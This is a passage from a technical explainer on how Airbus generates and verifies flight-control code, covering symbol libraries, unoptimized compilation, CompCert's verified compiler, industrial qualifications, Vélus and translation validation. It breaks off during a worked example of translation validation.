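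### Sheets, symbols and macros

The fullest public description of the process comes from two papers that Airbus engineers wrote with academic colleagues while evaluating a new compiler. One of them, *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software* (Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues, 2012), describes a test program that is functionally equivalent to a whole flight-control program. The test program has about 3,600 SCADE sheets built from a library of 145 symbols.

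Airbus makes all the symbols itself. Some are as simple as an absolute value, while others read a hardware input or send data over the aircraft's network. The sheets are all at one level, with no main sheet, and pass values to each other through their inputs and outputs. Airbus does not use Scade 6's state machines, mainly to keep the program's behaviour deterministic, and confines conditional statements to some of the library symbols. A separate, handwritten part of the software goes through its own specification and design.

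For each symbol a programmer writes a C macro, a named fragment of code that the C compiler's preprocessor pastes in wherever the name appears. The macros range from fewer than 10 lines to more than 100. The generator turns each sheet into a C function that consists of a sequence of macro calls. If the filter from the earlier sections were a sheet with two symbols, a lag and a limiter, the result might look like this (an illustration, not Airbus code):

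```c
#define LAG(u, k, prev, y) \
  { (y) = (prev) + (k) * ((u) - (prev)); (prev) = (y); }

#define LIMIT(y, max, out) \
  { if ((y) > (max)) (out) = (max); \
    else if ((y) < -(max)) (out) = -(max); \
    else (out) = (y); }

void sheet_12(void)
{
  static float mem = 0.0f, v = 0.0f;
  LAG(command, 0.1f, mem, v)
  LIMIT(v, 15.0f, surface)
}
```

Programmers wrote everything above `sheet_12`, and the generator wrote the function. It had to connect the right variables and place `LAG` before `LIMIT`, because the limiter uses the lag's output. If the two calls were reversed, the limiter would use the previous cycle's value of v, and the surface command would be one cycle late, as it was with the misplaced arrow in the Scade model. Testing each macro separately could not reveal the fault, because both would still be correct. Airbus qualified the generator as a development tool for Level A under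 DO-178B, and it relies mainly on that qualification to trust that the calls are in the right order and use the right variables.

The Airbus generator needs a shorter specification than KCG. KCG has to translate every construct of a language, whereas the Airbus tool needs rules for ordering calls and naming variables. The library defines what each block does, and people can read and test those definitions.

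### Why the compiler may not optimize

Airbus then compiles the C code with a commercial compiler. The compiler's makers do not share its internal details, so Airbus could not qualify it and has to verify its output instead. Verifying all of that output after every build would cost too much. Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues report in *Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software* that a program of a million lines has to be coded and verified within a few days, which leaves little or no time for manual work. This deadline recurs throughout a project. Ladier's development schedule has 25 software versions in four years, about one every two months.

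Airbus turned off compiler optimizations so that the compiler translates each symbol into one of a few fixed object-code patterns. The team tests each pattern once, to MC/DC coverage. For each new build, an automatic comparison then checks that every symbol matches one of its tested patterns. If a sheet held 20 symbols on average (an invented figure), the program would contain 72,000 uses of symbols, but the team would only have to test the patterns for 145 different symbols.

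The earlier paper's example of a symbol that adds two numbers shows how optimization would increase the number of code patterns. Without optimization, the symbol compiles to four instructions: load one input from memory, load the other, add them, and store the result. If the preceding symbol has just computed one of the inputs, an optimizing compiler keeps it in a register, a storage cell inside the processor. If the other input and the output can stay in registers too, only the addition remains. The symbol's code then depends on its neighbours, so the number of possible patterns grows with the number of ways to arrange symbols on a sheet.

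Fixed code patterns also help Airbus bound the worst-case execution time, because its analysis tool sometimes needs extra information about the code. For example, a symbol might convert a floating-point number to an integer and use it to look up a value in a ten-entry table. The tool cannot determine that the integer lies between 0 and 9, so it has to allow for the program reading any address in memory, and its estimate is far too high or unbounded. A small program supplies the range at the right instruction, which it finds by counting a fixed number of bytes from a marker in the symbol's code. If the compiler rearranged the instructions, the range would be attached to the wrong one.

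Airbus gives up speed for this predictability. On about 2,500 files of similar code, the same compiler with full optimization reduced the worst-case execution time by 18.4 percent. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, optimizes less but still reduced it by 12 percent.

Ansys' compiler test suite for KCG also relies on generated code being regular, but it tests only a sample. Airbus compares every symbol in the actual flight code with a tested pattern, which is stronger evidence about that program. This output check takes little effort because Airbus restricted what the generator and the compiler may produce. It would not apply to C code that a language model wrote freely, because that code would not consist of 145 known pieces.

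### What Airbus trusts and what it checks

The process combines all of these kinds of evidence.

| Step | Carried out by | Grounds for accepting the result |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the sheets | Engineers | Reviews, simulation, ground and flight tests |
| Write a macro for each symbol | Programmers | Unit tests or proofs on the library |
| Order the macro calls | Airbus's generator | Qualification of the generator |
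| Compile to object code | Bought compiler, optimizations off | Comparison of each symbol with tested patterns |
| Assemble and link | Bought tools | Integration tests on the target computer |
| Bound the execution time | Analysis tool | Qualification as a verification tool, with a processor model built by Airbus and the tool's vendor |

The pattern comparison would miss an ordering mistake by the generator, since every symbol would still match. Integration tests might catch it if one exercised that sheet and the one-cycle delay was large enough to notice.

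The aircraft's design provides another defence. Each flight-control computer has a control channel, which commands the surfaces, and a monitoring channel, which computes the same commands separately. If their results differ by more than a set threshold for long enough, the computer disconnects and another takes over. On the early A340, the generator for the primary computers had a separate code translator for each channel, so a fault in one translator would tend to make the channels disagree. But all three primary computers run the same software, so the same fault could disconnect them one after another. Partly for this reason, Airbus wrote the secondary computers' code by hand. Briere and colleagues stress that these differences are an extra precaution and that Airbus does not relax the quality required of each program because of them.

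The comparison between channels can also miss small errors. According to Briere and colleagues, the threshold has to be wide enough to allow for sensor inaccuracy and for the two channels running slightly out of sync. They say Airbus assesses how an undetected error below the threshold would affect the aircraft's handling and structure. Suppose one translator wrote the filter's gain as 0.11 instead of 0.1. After a step to 20 degrees, the two channels would differ by 20(0.9^k − 0.89^k) before limiting, with a peak of 0.74 degrees in cycle 9. If the threshold were 1 degree, a value chosen here for illustration, the computer would not disconnect. If the sheet itself gave the wrong limit and both translators used it, the channels would agree exactly and the comparison would miss the error.

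Automatic coding also helps to find errors on the sheets. Airbus runs the specification in simulators before the flight code exists, so engineers can fly a control law soon after drawing it. The simulators' coding tool shares parts with the one for the flight computers. Briere and colleagues consider this an advantage because it makes the simulation better evidence about the real software. They do not discuss the drawback that a fault in the shared parts would affect both the simulator and the aircraft, so comparing the two would not expose it. An engineer might still notice that the simulated aircraft flew badly.

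### Published figures on errors and cost

No sound source was found for a fall in coding errors per thousand lines after Airbus switched to generated code, which would be the obvious evidence that generation worked. The Airbus accounts by Briere, Traverse, Ladier and their colleagues describe the benefits but give no error counts from before and after the switch.

Camus and Dion write of the A340-500's secondary computer, "No coding errors were found in the code generated by SCADE". They do not say how many tests or flight hours this is based on, or what would have counted as a coding error. The statement is plausible, since a qualified generator should introduce no coding errors, but it comes from the company selling the generator and leaves out specification errors, such as a wrong gain on a specification sheet.

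Counting errors per line would also make automatic coding look better than it is. Suppose a function written by hand takes 10,000 lines and contains 20 errors, or 2 per thousand lines. If a generator produced 40,000 lines for the same function and also left 20 errors, the rate would drop to 0.5 per thousand. A fair comparison would count errors per function and separate specification errors from coding errors.

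The cost figures are easier to trace. Camus and Dion report that Airbus measured a 50 percent cut in development cost and modification cycles three to four times shorter than with manual coding. They cite *Cost effectiveness of formal methods in the development of avionics systems* (Pilarski, 1998), a paper from inside Aerospatiale. But Airbus measured its own generator, and Camus and Dion only assert that SCADE is as efficient. Pilarski's abstract attributes "significant cost savings" to formal methods in general, which Aerospatiale had been using since the early 1980s. Over the same period the company had adopted an unambiguous notation, moved simulation ahead of coding and begun to reuse code from one aircraft on the next. Any of these changes would reduce cost without a generator, and no published work separates their effects.

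Camus and Dion estimate that an unqualified generator, which only saves people from writing the code, cuts costs by 15 to 20 percent. They advertise a 50 percent cut for a qualified generator, which suggests that most of the saving comes from verification work that qualification makes unnecessary.

### What 50 million flight hours show

Ladier also reports that the A320 family's spoiler and elevator computer, which has about 100,000 lines of code, had flown more than 50 million hours on 3,333 aircraft by 2008 with no software bug detected in flight.

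This may not be a record of generated code. Airbus began automatic coding on the A320, but the published accounts do not specify whether it covered this computer, and on the early A340 Airbus still coded the corresponding computer by hand. The record may therefore be due as much to careful programming as to any tool.

Even if all the code had been generated, 50 million hours would not be enough to demonstrate that it meets aviation's reliability target. Regulations require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which for physical faults means about one per billion flight hours. If a fault occurs at a constant rate and none appears in T hours, the rate is below about 3/T with 95 percent confidence. For 50 million hours, that gives an upper limit of 6 per 100 million hours, 60 times the target. Reaching the target would take 3 billion hours without a failure, all on the same software.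 The aviation authorities don't ask for this. Ladier quotes their guidance that it is generally "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" that remain after testing, which is why DO-178B concentrates on how people develop and verify the software.

Most of the hours were also flown in ordinary conditions, so a fault that needs an unusual combination of sensor values may go unnoticed for decades. One such fault appeared in 2008, when an A330 pitched down because of the way its flight-control algorithm handled faulty data. The fault was in the design, so a record of faithful code generation would not have revealed it. The two in-service failures that Traverse and colleagues report were in hardware. An A320 lost both of its elevator and aileron computers when they overheated after an air-conditioning failure, and on an A340 one failed component temporarily disabled all three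 primary computers. Both cases support the decision to build two different types of computer, but neither is evidence about the code generators.

Service history can still give some confidence in the generated code. A symbol that appears on hundreds of sheets is exercised on every flight, so a gross error in its macro or in how the generator handles it would probably have shown up. Some of that confidence carries over to the next aircraft, because new controllers use the same library and generator. Less carries over when the tool changes or the symbols appear in unfamiliar combinations. An AI generator that a company replaces every few months, and that doesn't build from fixed parts, would have almost no relevant service history after each replacement. In any case, Bedin França and colleagues wrote in the earlier paper that tools "validated by experience" are not acceptable for developing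 software this critical.

### Proof in place of unit tests

A formal proof can cover every possible input, while tests and flight hours cover only those that occurred. In 1999 Randimbivololona and colleagues described Aerospatiale's plan to use formal proof in its development process. They argued that avionics software suited the technique because coding rules keep each module small and the loops are simple, such as filling or searching an array. Loops are usually the hardest part of an automatic proof. Since 2001 Airbus has been introducing formal verification tools into its avionics development, and for some functions a proof has replaced the unit tests.

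The engineer first writes a contract for a piece of C code, stating the assumptions about its inputs and the guarantees about its outputs. For the limiter, the guarantee might be that the output lies between −15 and 15 and equals the input whenever the input is in that range. A proof tool then checks each path through the code. If the input y is greater than 15, the code returns 15, which meets the guarantee. If y is below −15, the code returns −15, which also meets it. On the last path neither comparison was true, so y should be in range, and the code returns it unchanged.

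The last step fails when the input is NaN ("not a number"), a special floating-point value that results from operations such as 0/0. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so the limiter passes NaN through to the surface command. A tester who tries a range of angles would never see this, but the proof fails until the engineer adds the assumption that y is a number. Someone then has to prove that the lag never produces NaN, which requires the same assumption about the lag's input, and so on back through the program to a sensor input that the software checks.

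Formal proofs suit a symbol library because one proof of a macro holds for every sheet that uses the macro within the proof's assumptions. According to the 2012 account, low-level verification can check a symbol's outputs with tests, formal proofs or both. Under DO-178C, a proof tool that replaces unit tests would need to be qualified to TQL-4 for Level A software.

There is little published evidence of how much the proofs saved. Camus and Dion cite Pilarski for an Airbus projection that proof techniques might cut costs by another 10 percent, and add that large-scale use would have to confirm it. Airbus made the projection before it put the tools into production.

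A unit test runs the compiled function, so it checks both the programmer's C and the compiler. A proof about the C code covers only the C, so a team that replaces the test with a proof still needs evidence that the compiler translated the macro correctly. Airbus gets that evidence from the tested patterns, which exist only because the compiler doesn't optimize. In the earlier paper, Bedin França and colleagues proposed proving the source code with Caveat and Frama-C, tools that Airbus already knew, and relying on a correctness proof of the compiler for the object code. One tested pattern for each symbol would then be enough, and the compiler could optimize the rest.

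## CompCert and the proof of a compiler

The Airbus engineers' proposal depends on a compiler that a team can trust even when it optimizes. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves as the source code specifies. Xavier Leroy of the French research institute Inria, Sandrine Blazy of the University of Rennes and their colleagues developed it, and the German company AbsInt has sold it since 2015. CompCert accepts almost all of C and generates code for PowerPC, ARM, RISC-V and x86 processors.

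### The case for a proof

The evidence for KCG shows that its makers worked carefully and tested it widely. But compilers are unusually hard to test, as Leroy (2018) explains in *Trust in compilers, code generators, and software verification tools*. Their optimization algorithms are intricate, and any test suite covers very few of the programs they could receive. The C standard also has more than 200 kinds of undefined behaviour (operations whose effect it leaves open, such as division by zero), and compiler writers sometimes misread the standard.

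Unlike a flight controller, a compiler can be specified in one sentence: if compilation succeeds, the generated code behaves as the source program prescribes. That sentence covers every program the compiler will ever translate, and it can be stated as a theorem once the source and target languages are defined mathematically.

Most of CompCert and all of its proof are written in Coq (since renamed Rocq), a proof assistant. A person states definitions and theorems and guides the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The whole development has about 100,000 lines and took six person-years. By Leroy's count, the compiler makes up 15 percent of it, the definitions of the languages 8 percent and the proof scripts 54 percent. A reviewer who trusts Coq can skip the proof scripts and concentrate on the theorem and the definitions it uses. In *Compiling avionics software with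 a formally verified compiler*, Blazy (2014) concluded that, because of the proof, a DO-178C qualification argument need not discuss CompCert's intermediate languages, algorithms or optimizations.

### The semantic preservation theorem

To state the theorem precisely, CompCert defines a program's behaviour as how an execution ends, if it ends, together with a trace of its input and output events in order. In *CompCert*, Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016) count all system calls and all reads and writes of volatile variables as events. A volatile variable in C is a memory location that hardware may also read or change, such as a sensor register. Arithmetic and ordinary memory accesses do not appear in the trace, so the compiler may rearrange or remove them.

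Suppose the filter from the earlier sections reads the command u from one volatile location and writes its output to another. For the 20-degree step, it runs for ever and produces this trace, apart from rounding:

read 20, write 2, read 20, write 3.8, read 20, write 5.42, …

Now let S be a source program, C the compiled program and b a behaviour, and write "S ⇓ b" for "S can behave as b". The theorem is:

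∀ S, C, b:  compile(S) = OK(C) ∧ C ⇓ b  ⟹  ∃ b′: S ⇓ b′ ∧ b′ ⊑ b

If CompCert compiles S without reporting an error, then every behaviour of the compiled program is either a behaviour of the source program or an improvement on one. The relation b′ ⊑ b holds if b′ and b are equal, or if b′ ends in a run-time error and b has the same trace up to that point.

The theorem matches each behaviour of the compiled program to one the source allows, rather than the reverse, because C often allows several behaviours. If f prints "f" and g prints "g", the expression `f() + g()` may print fg or gf. CompCert calls g first, so the compiled program can print only gf, which the source allows.

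CompCert's correctness theorem applies only when compilation succeeds. CompCert may reject a program, for instance because it exceeds the compiler's capacity, and a compiler that rejected every program would still satisfy the theorem. Users therefore have to check whether CompCert accepts their code.

The other condition, implied by the word "improvement", is that the source program has no undefined behaviour. If it does, the compiled program may do anything from that point on. Leroy and colleagues give the example of a program that writes to the third element of a two-element array. The compiled program might overwrite unused memory and finish normally, or overwrite a return address and jump to a meaningless location. The compiler might also delete the write because nothing uses the array.

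Ordinary compilers use the same freedom. One Linux driver read data through a pointer before checking whether the pointer was null. Reading through a null pointer is undefined behavior in C, so GCC assumed the pointer was valid and deleted the check, which opened a security hole.

If another tool has shown that S has no run-time errors, the theorem guarantees that every behaviour of C is exactly a behaviour of S, so the compiled program has no run-time errors either. Any property of the trace that a team has proved about the source, such as "the output never exceeds 15 degrees", also holds for the compiled code. But the trace records no times, so the team still has to bound the execution time separately.

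Ansys' compiler tests and Airbus's pattern comparison both rely on generated code being regular, and a language model's C may not be. CompCert's theorem covers every C program without undefined behaviour, so it gives the same guarantee for regular and irregular code. The theorem could not cover the AI generator's own step from English to C, because a requirement written in English has no formal semantics to preserve.

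### The compiler's passes

CompCert translates source code into assembly in many small steps. Leroy and colleagues count 20 passes and 11 intermediate languages between the source file and the executable.

| Stage | What happens | Covered by the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | An external tool expands macros and inserts header files | No |
| Parsing | CompCert turns the text into a tree and works out the types | The parser only |
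| Front end | CompCert fixes the order of evaluation, makes type conversions explicit and simplifies loops | Yes |
| Back end | CompCert chooses instructions, optimizes, assigns variables to registers and lays out the stack | Yes |
| Assembling and linking | External tools turn the assembly code into an executable | No |

CompCert's optimizations are modest. It computes constants in advance, reuses earlier results and removes useless code, but in 2016 it did not optimize loops. On PowerPC and ARM, the code it generated at that time ran at least twice as fast as GCC's unoptimized code and about 20 percent slower than GCC's code at optimization level 3.

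### A simulation argument for one pass

CompCert's authors proved each pass correct separately, with a technique called simulation. One pass breaks long expressions into single operations. In simplified form, it does this to the filter:

```
source:    y = y + 0.1 * (u - y)

compiled:  t1 = u - y
           t2 = 0.1 * t1
           y  = y + t2
```

The proof first defines when a state of the source program matches a state of the compiled program. Here they match if both programs have reached corresponding points and u, y and the output have the same values in both. The temporary variables t1 and t2 may hold any values.

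At start-up y is zero in both programs, so the states match. Suppose they also match just before the assignment. The source program computes the new y in one step. The compiled program takes three steps, but it starts from the same u and y, so t1 equals u − y, t2 equals a tenth of t1, and its new y equals the source program's. The states match again, and neither program has produced an event.

When the source program later writes its output to the actuator, the compiled program writes the same value, because matching states have equal outputs. By induction, the states match at every step, so the two traces are identical.

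The proof would fail if the pass had a bug. For example, if the pass reused the output variable in place of t1, the two outputs would differ after the assignment and the states would no longer match. The proof would also fail if the pass rewrote the assignment as `y = 0.9*y + 0.1*u`. That formula is algebraically equal, but it can round differently in floating-point arithmetic, and the traces could diverge over many cycles.

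When a pass removes a useless assignment, the source program takes a step and the compiled program takes none. This is harmless unless it goes on forever, which could happen if a faulty pass deleted the whole body of an endless loop. A controller is an endless loop, so the proof for any pass that deletes code must also rule this out.

Blazy (2025) describes the remedy in *Verified compilation*. The proof assigns each source state a measure, such as a natural number, that must fall whenever the source program takes a step and the compiled program doesn't. A number that starts at 3 can fall only three times, so the compiled program must eventually take a step too.

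The simulation starts from the source program, but the theorem starts from the compiled one. The simulation is still enough to prove the theorem because assembly code is deterministic, meaning it has only one behaviour for given inputs. If the compiled program can behave like the source, it can't behave in any other way. Leroy and colleagues report 15 such simulations. Each pass takes the previous one's output as its input, so the simulations combine into one for the whole compiler.

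### Annotations that survive optimization

Airbus's way of telling its timing tool the range of a variable, by counting bytes in a fixed code pattern, fails once the compiler optimizes. Bedin França and colleagues therefore added annotations to CompCert. For an index i into a ten-entry table, a programmer writes this in the C code of the symbol:

```c
__builtin_annot("a3: entered with %1 = from 0 to 9", i);
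```

In CompCert's formal semantics, this line prints its text and the value of i, which adds an event to the trace. The theorem guarantees that the compiled program produces the same event, in the same order and with the same value. The assembly code contains no instruction for this line, only a comment in which the compiler has replaced `%1` with the register or memory location that holds i.

In the engineers' example, the same symbol occurs twice in a row, and the compiler generates different instructions for the second one because it reuses earlier results. Both comments still correctly name register r3, and a script passes the range to the timing tool. With the old compiler, the team had to re-examine the code patterns every time the symbol library changed.

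The proof guarantees that i is in r3, but not that i lies between 0 and 9. The programmer supplies that range, and if it is wrong, the bound on execution time is wrong too.

Annotations can also mark the start and end of each library symbol and record its inputs and outputs. CompCert then can't reorder the symbols or change the values that pass between them. The engineers considered using this so that a test of one symbol would be valid for every piece of code CompCert generates for it. However, the compiler has to keep every annotated value available, even one it could otherwise have optimized away.

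### The Airbus evaluation

Bedin França and colleagues then measured the gains from CompCert on a complete program. They kept Airbus's usual chain but compiled about 3,600 generated files, one per SCADE sheet, with CompCert 1.9. The usual compiler still compiled the handwritten parts and did the assembling and linking. The target was the MPC755, the kind of PowerPC processor that Airbus flight computers use. The baseline was the usual compiler with the settings of a real flight-control program, without optimization. CompCert's code carried annotations for the symbols' inputs and outputs.

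The average WCET of the program's tasks fell by 10.6 percent and the code shrank by 13.8 percent. Most of the time saved came from keeping values in registers, whereas the ordinary compiler stored every symbol's inputs and outputs in memory. The gain varied with the kind of sheet. In this table, "small" and "large" mean the lowest and highest tenth of the sheets.

| Sheets | WCET | Code size |
|---|---|---|
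| Small WCET | −10.6% | −12.9% |
| Average WCET | −12.6% | −14.3% |
| Large WCET | −3.8% | −12.4% |
| Small code size | −2.0% | −14.6% |
| Average code size | −10.7% | −13.6% |
| Large code size | −7.7% | −14.2% |

Sheets with a large WCET gained little, often because they spend much of their time waiting for hardware, which no compiler can speed up. On long sheets, CompCert sometimes ran out of registers and had to keep values in memory. The sheets with the least code gained least, and a few became slower, because CompCert added longer instruction sequences at the start and end of each function. The ordinary compiler also sometimes used better instructions, for example when computing the addresses of volatile variables.

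All these times are upper bounds from an analysis tool, not measurements on an aircraft. The comparison shows what Airbus would gain over its own practice, not how CompCert compares with an optimizing compiler. In 2012 a newer version, CompCert 1.10, lowered the bound by an average of 13.5 percent per file on what Blazy identifies as A380 code. That average is over files rather than tasks, so it alone doesn't show that the newer version was better.

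The evaluation left open how an authority would treat such a compiler under DO-178. The engineers argued that the usual comparison of source code with object code was still feasible, because CompCert removes computations but leaves the branching structure largely intact.

### Csmith and the bugs in compilers

In 2008 Eide and Regehr tested thirteen production-quality C compilers on volatile variables, which controllers use to read their sensors. All thirteen sometimes generated incorrect code.

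Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr then built Csmith, described in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Csmith generates random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour, so each program has one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. A difference showed that at least one compiler was wrong, without anyone having to work out the correct output beforehand.

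"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that uncovered more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently generated wrong code for others.

CompCert was among these compilers, and its bugs were outside the proof. Version 1.6 computed `-1 <= (1 && x)` as false, although `1 && x` is always 0 or 1. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, which had no proof at the time. Leroy later extended the proof to cover the type conversions involved. In other cases, CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC omitted the limit on the size of a number in an instruction. As a result, CompCert generated instructions that the processor doesn't have, and the assembler rejected them.

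By early 2011 the researchers could no longer get the development version of CompCert to generate wrong code, despite about six CPU-years of trying. AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation* quotes their observation that "the middle-end bugs we found in all other compilers are absent". The middle end performs most optimizations, and CompCert's proof covers it.

Csmith is good independent evidence because its developers had no part in the proof and were looking for failures. The bugs they found were in unproved code and in the description of the processor. Both belong to CompCert's trusted base, where failures remain possible.

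### The trusted base

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examine what must be correct for the theorem to hold in practice. They start with Coq, which checks the proof, because a bug in its kernel could let it accept a false one. Coq's developers have found on average one critical bug a year. Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that one of these bugs undermines CompCert. Someone would have had to trigger it by mistake, inspection would have had to miss it, and the resulting wrong optimization would have had to occur too rarely for tests to catch. This argument assumes that the people who wrote the proof were not looking for loopholes.

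A program called the extractor translates CompCert's Coq code into OCaml, the language KCG's makers also chose, and the OCaml compiler turns it into an executable. An error in either program could make the compiler that runs differ from the compiler in the proof. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no such error that affects CompCert. They note that CompCert may be the only major project to use the extractor, so few other users would expose its faults.

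Axioms, which Coq accepts without proof, are another possible weakness. Suppose a programmer writes an axiom to declare a natural number below 10 but types 0 instead of 10. No natural number is below 0, and Coq can prove anything from this false assumption, including that a broken compiler is correct. CompCert uses three standard logical axioms, which mathematicians have shown to be consistent with Coq's logic.

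CompCert also calls some handwritten OCaml code, including the register allocator, which decides which register holds each variable. The proof does not depend on this code being correct, and a checker that has itself been proved correct examines each allocation. A subtle risk remains because Coq assumes that a function always returns the same output for the same input, and an OCaml function that keeps state between calls may not.

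Finally, the definitions of C and of each assembly language must describe the real languages. CompCert includes an interpreter that executes C programs according to its formal definition, so people can test the definition on examples. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) adds several unproved steps to the list, including parts of the front end and the code that expands operations such as memory copies into actual instructions.

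At least one industrial user has reduced the unproved part of CompCert. Framatome builds reactor-protection systems, checks their generated C against the block diagrams with an independent tool, and then compiles it with CompCert. The C contains thousands of small copies in a row, and CompCert's code for them was about twice as large and twice as slow as GCC's. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) merges neighbouring copies and replaces CompCert's unproved expansion of copies with a largely proved one.

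Kreckel and Bérard (2026) report in *Certified Translation in TXS Core* that, on code from a real reactor-protection system, the affected sections became 1.9 times smaller and faster, about level with GCC. They still expect comprehensive tests of the finished system, because no proof of the translation can replace them.

### How MTU qualified CompCert

MTU Friedrichshafen makes diesel engines for the emergency generators that power a nuclear plant's control and cooling systems if the grid fails. A digital unit keeps each engine stopped or at the demanded speed. Its control algorithms come from a SCADE model, and programmers wrote the rest of its software in C and some assembly.

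MTU had used an ordinary commercial compiler with a good record, but new bugs still appeared from time to time. MTU had to assess each one and sometimes change its code and review checklists. When the supplier stopped supporting that version, MTU could either pay the supplier to check whether newly found bugs affected the old version or qualify a newer version with a commercial test suite. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018), in *CompCert*, a paper from AbsInt, MTU and CompCert's developers, write that neither option was satisfactory.

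MTU qualifies critical tools on three kinds of evidence: a structured development process, good user experience, and validation that the tool works reliably. It applied this scheme to CompCert under the nuclear standard IEC 60880 and the general safety standard IEC 61508. For validation, it divided the path from source code to executable into parts.

| Part | Tool | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No undefined behaviour in the source | Astrée, a static analyser | Astrée's own qualification |
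| Preprocessing | GCC | A test suite that covers the C features MTU allows, with a tool to enforce the restriction |
| Compiling | CompCert | The proof, plus a public test suite |
| Assembling and linking | GCC | A comparison of each executable with CompCert's assembly code, plus past use |
| Behaviour of the controller | The finished unit | Tests on a simulator and then on an engine |

The proof replaced the hardest part of the old qualification because it covers all the optimizations, which traditional methods struggle with most. The tests covered what the proof leaves out, namely preprocessing, assembling, linking and some of the parsing. AbsInt's tool Valex made the comparison in the fourth row by disassembling the executable and matching each function with the code CompCert had generated. MTU's final case still included evidence on development and use, so the company added the proof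 to its scheme rather than replacing the whole scheme. AbsInt also later added a test suite, SuperTest, to the qualification kit it sells with CompCert.

Switching to CompCert required only one change to the C code to fit the language subset. The programmers also had to write some interrupt handling in assembly, because CompCert did not support the old compiler's special instruction for it.

Because MTU could now turn on optimizations, the worst-case response time for one control cycle fell by 28 percent and stack use fell by about 40 percent. These reductions are larger than Airbus's, but MTU's program and old compiler differed from Airbus's. MTU's version also used a PowerPC addressing method that Airbus had only planned to try.

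According to AbsInt, MTU completed the qualification in November 2017. The qualification reached category A of IEC 60880, which covers the functions most important to nuclear safety.

### CompCert in aviation today

At the beginning of 2026, CompCert was qualified for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation of the ATR 42 and 72, two regional turboprop airliners. Aviation had evaluated CompCert for years before then, but no certification credit had been publicly reported. According to the CompCert project's website, AbsInt did the work with guidance from Airbus, and this was the first time anyone could claim credit under DO-178C, DO-333 and DO-330 for using a compiler.

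AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* describes the certification credit for relying on CompCert to show that properties of the source code also hold for the object code, even with optimizations on. If the team proves that the C code meets its low-level requirements, it can omit some of the tests that would show this for the object code. When Airbus replaced unit tests with proofs, it still had to close this gap between source and object code. In the announcement, AbsInt promises less testing but gives no figures, and it states neither the computer's software level nor the tool qualification level.

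An authority has accepted the argument for one computer on one aircraft family, and the next applicant must make the case again. AbsInt has also listed as CompCert users Airbus's Toulouse plant, for undisclosed projects, and the Technical University of Munich, for developing flight-control and navigation algorithms. Neither entry shows that CompCert compiles the flight-control software of an airliner in service. The A380 results don't show this either, because they came from an evaluation.

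### Vélus, from the model to machine code

CompCert's theorem covers compilation only from C onward, so in a SCADE project, confidence in the step from the design model to C still depends on KCG's qualification. Vélus, a research compiler built on CompCert, extends the proof to that step for Lustre, the language from which Scade developed. Bourke, Brun and colleagues presented it in 2017 in *A Formally Verified Compiler for Lustre*.

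A Lustre program defines whole sequences of values, whereas a C program changes values in memory one instruction at a time. *The CoCompiler* (2025) summarizes the stages in which Vélus translates Lustre into C. Vélus first rewrites the program in a simpler form of Lustre. It then turns each sequence into a state with a rule for moving to the next cycle. For the filter, the state is the remembered y and the rule computes the new y from u. At this stage the order of the equations still doesn't matter.

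Vélus then orders the equations by dependency, as KCG does. Finally it generates an object with its own memory and two methods. For the filter, they might look like this (an illustration, with the limiter shortened):

```
memory y
reset():  y = 0
step(u):  py = y
          y  = py + 0.1 * (u - py)
          return limit(y, 15)
```

The result closely resembles KCG-style C code, with its separate reset and cycle functions. Vélus translates it into Clight, one of CompCert's intermediate languages, and CompCert compiles the Clight to assembly. Each stage has a machine-checked proof. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes the final theorem, which relates the behaviour of a Lustre program directly to the assembly code.

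Such a theorem would rule out mistakes in ordering the equations, like the one-cycle delay in the Airbus illustration. The team also would not need a separate argument that the C code fits what the compiler expects. But neither proof would reveal a wrong limit in the model.

Vélus has not replaced KCG. It compiles Lustre, and Scade 6 adds a good deal to that language. Blazy lists Vélus among the research projects that build on CompCert, not among the compiler's industrial uses. The 2026 experience report considered adapting Vélus to Copilot, a similar stream language for runtime monitoring, but concluded that either adapting it or writing a new verified compiler would take considerable resources, even though the core languages are very close. A company with its own modelling language would likewise have to define that language formally and prove a translation into Clight before it could reuse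 CompCert's proof for the remaining steps.

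## Leaving the generator untrusted and checking each output

A proof such as CompCert's covers every program the compiler translates. To certify one aircraft, a manufacturer only has to show that the generator correctly translated the model for that aircraft. It can do this by comparing the code with the model after every run, without qualifying the generator, proving it correct or even knowing how it works.

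In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed checking each output of a compiler instead of proving the compiler correct. They objected to compiler proofs because even a minor revision of the compiler means redoing the proof, which tends to freeze the compiler's design. If a tool compares only the input and the output, developers can keep improving the generator. But the comparison has to run again for every build, so it is practical only if automated.

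No algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent. Equivalence is easier to check for generated controllers because their code is a single endless loop, and one pass through the loop corresponds to one cycle of the model. Each pass contains no unbounded loops and uses no dynamic memory.

### Translation validation of the filter

Suppose a faulty generator receives the filter's design model, which limits only the output, and produces this code:

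```c
y = y + 0.1f * (u - y);
if (y > 15.0f)        y = 15.0f;
else if (y < -15.0f)  y = -15.0f;
out = y;
```

The code also limits the stored value. To find the fault, the checker first translates the model and the code into the same mathematical form, a transition system. A transition system has a set of variables, a condition on their starting values, and a formula that relates their values in one cycle to those in the next.

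The C code can assign y twice in one pass, but a variable in a formula can have only one value, so the checker gives y a new name at each assignment. Let m be the value stored by the model's delay, s the value stored by the code, and lim(x) the value of x limited to the range −15 to 15. A prime marks the value stored for the next cycle.

```
model:   y     = m + 0.1*(u - m)
         out_m = lim(y)
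         m'    = y

code:    y1    = s + 0.1*(u - s)
         y2    = lim(y1)
         out_c = y2
         s'    = y2
```

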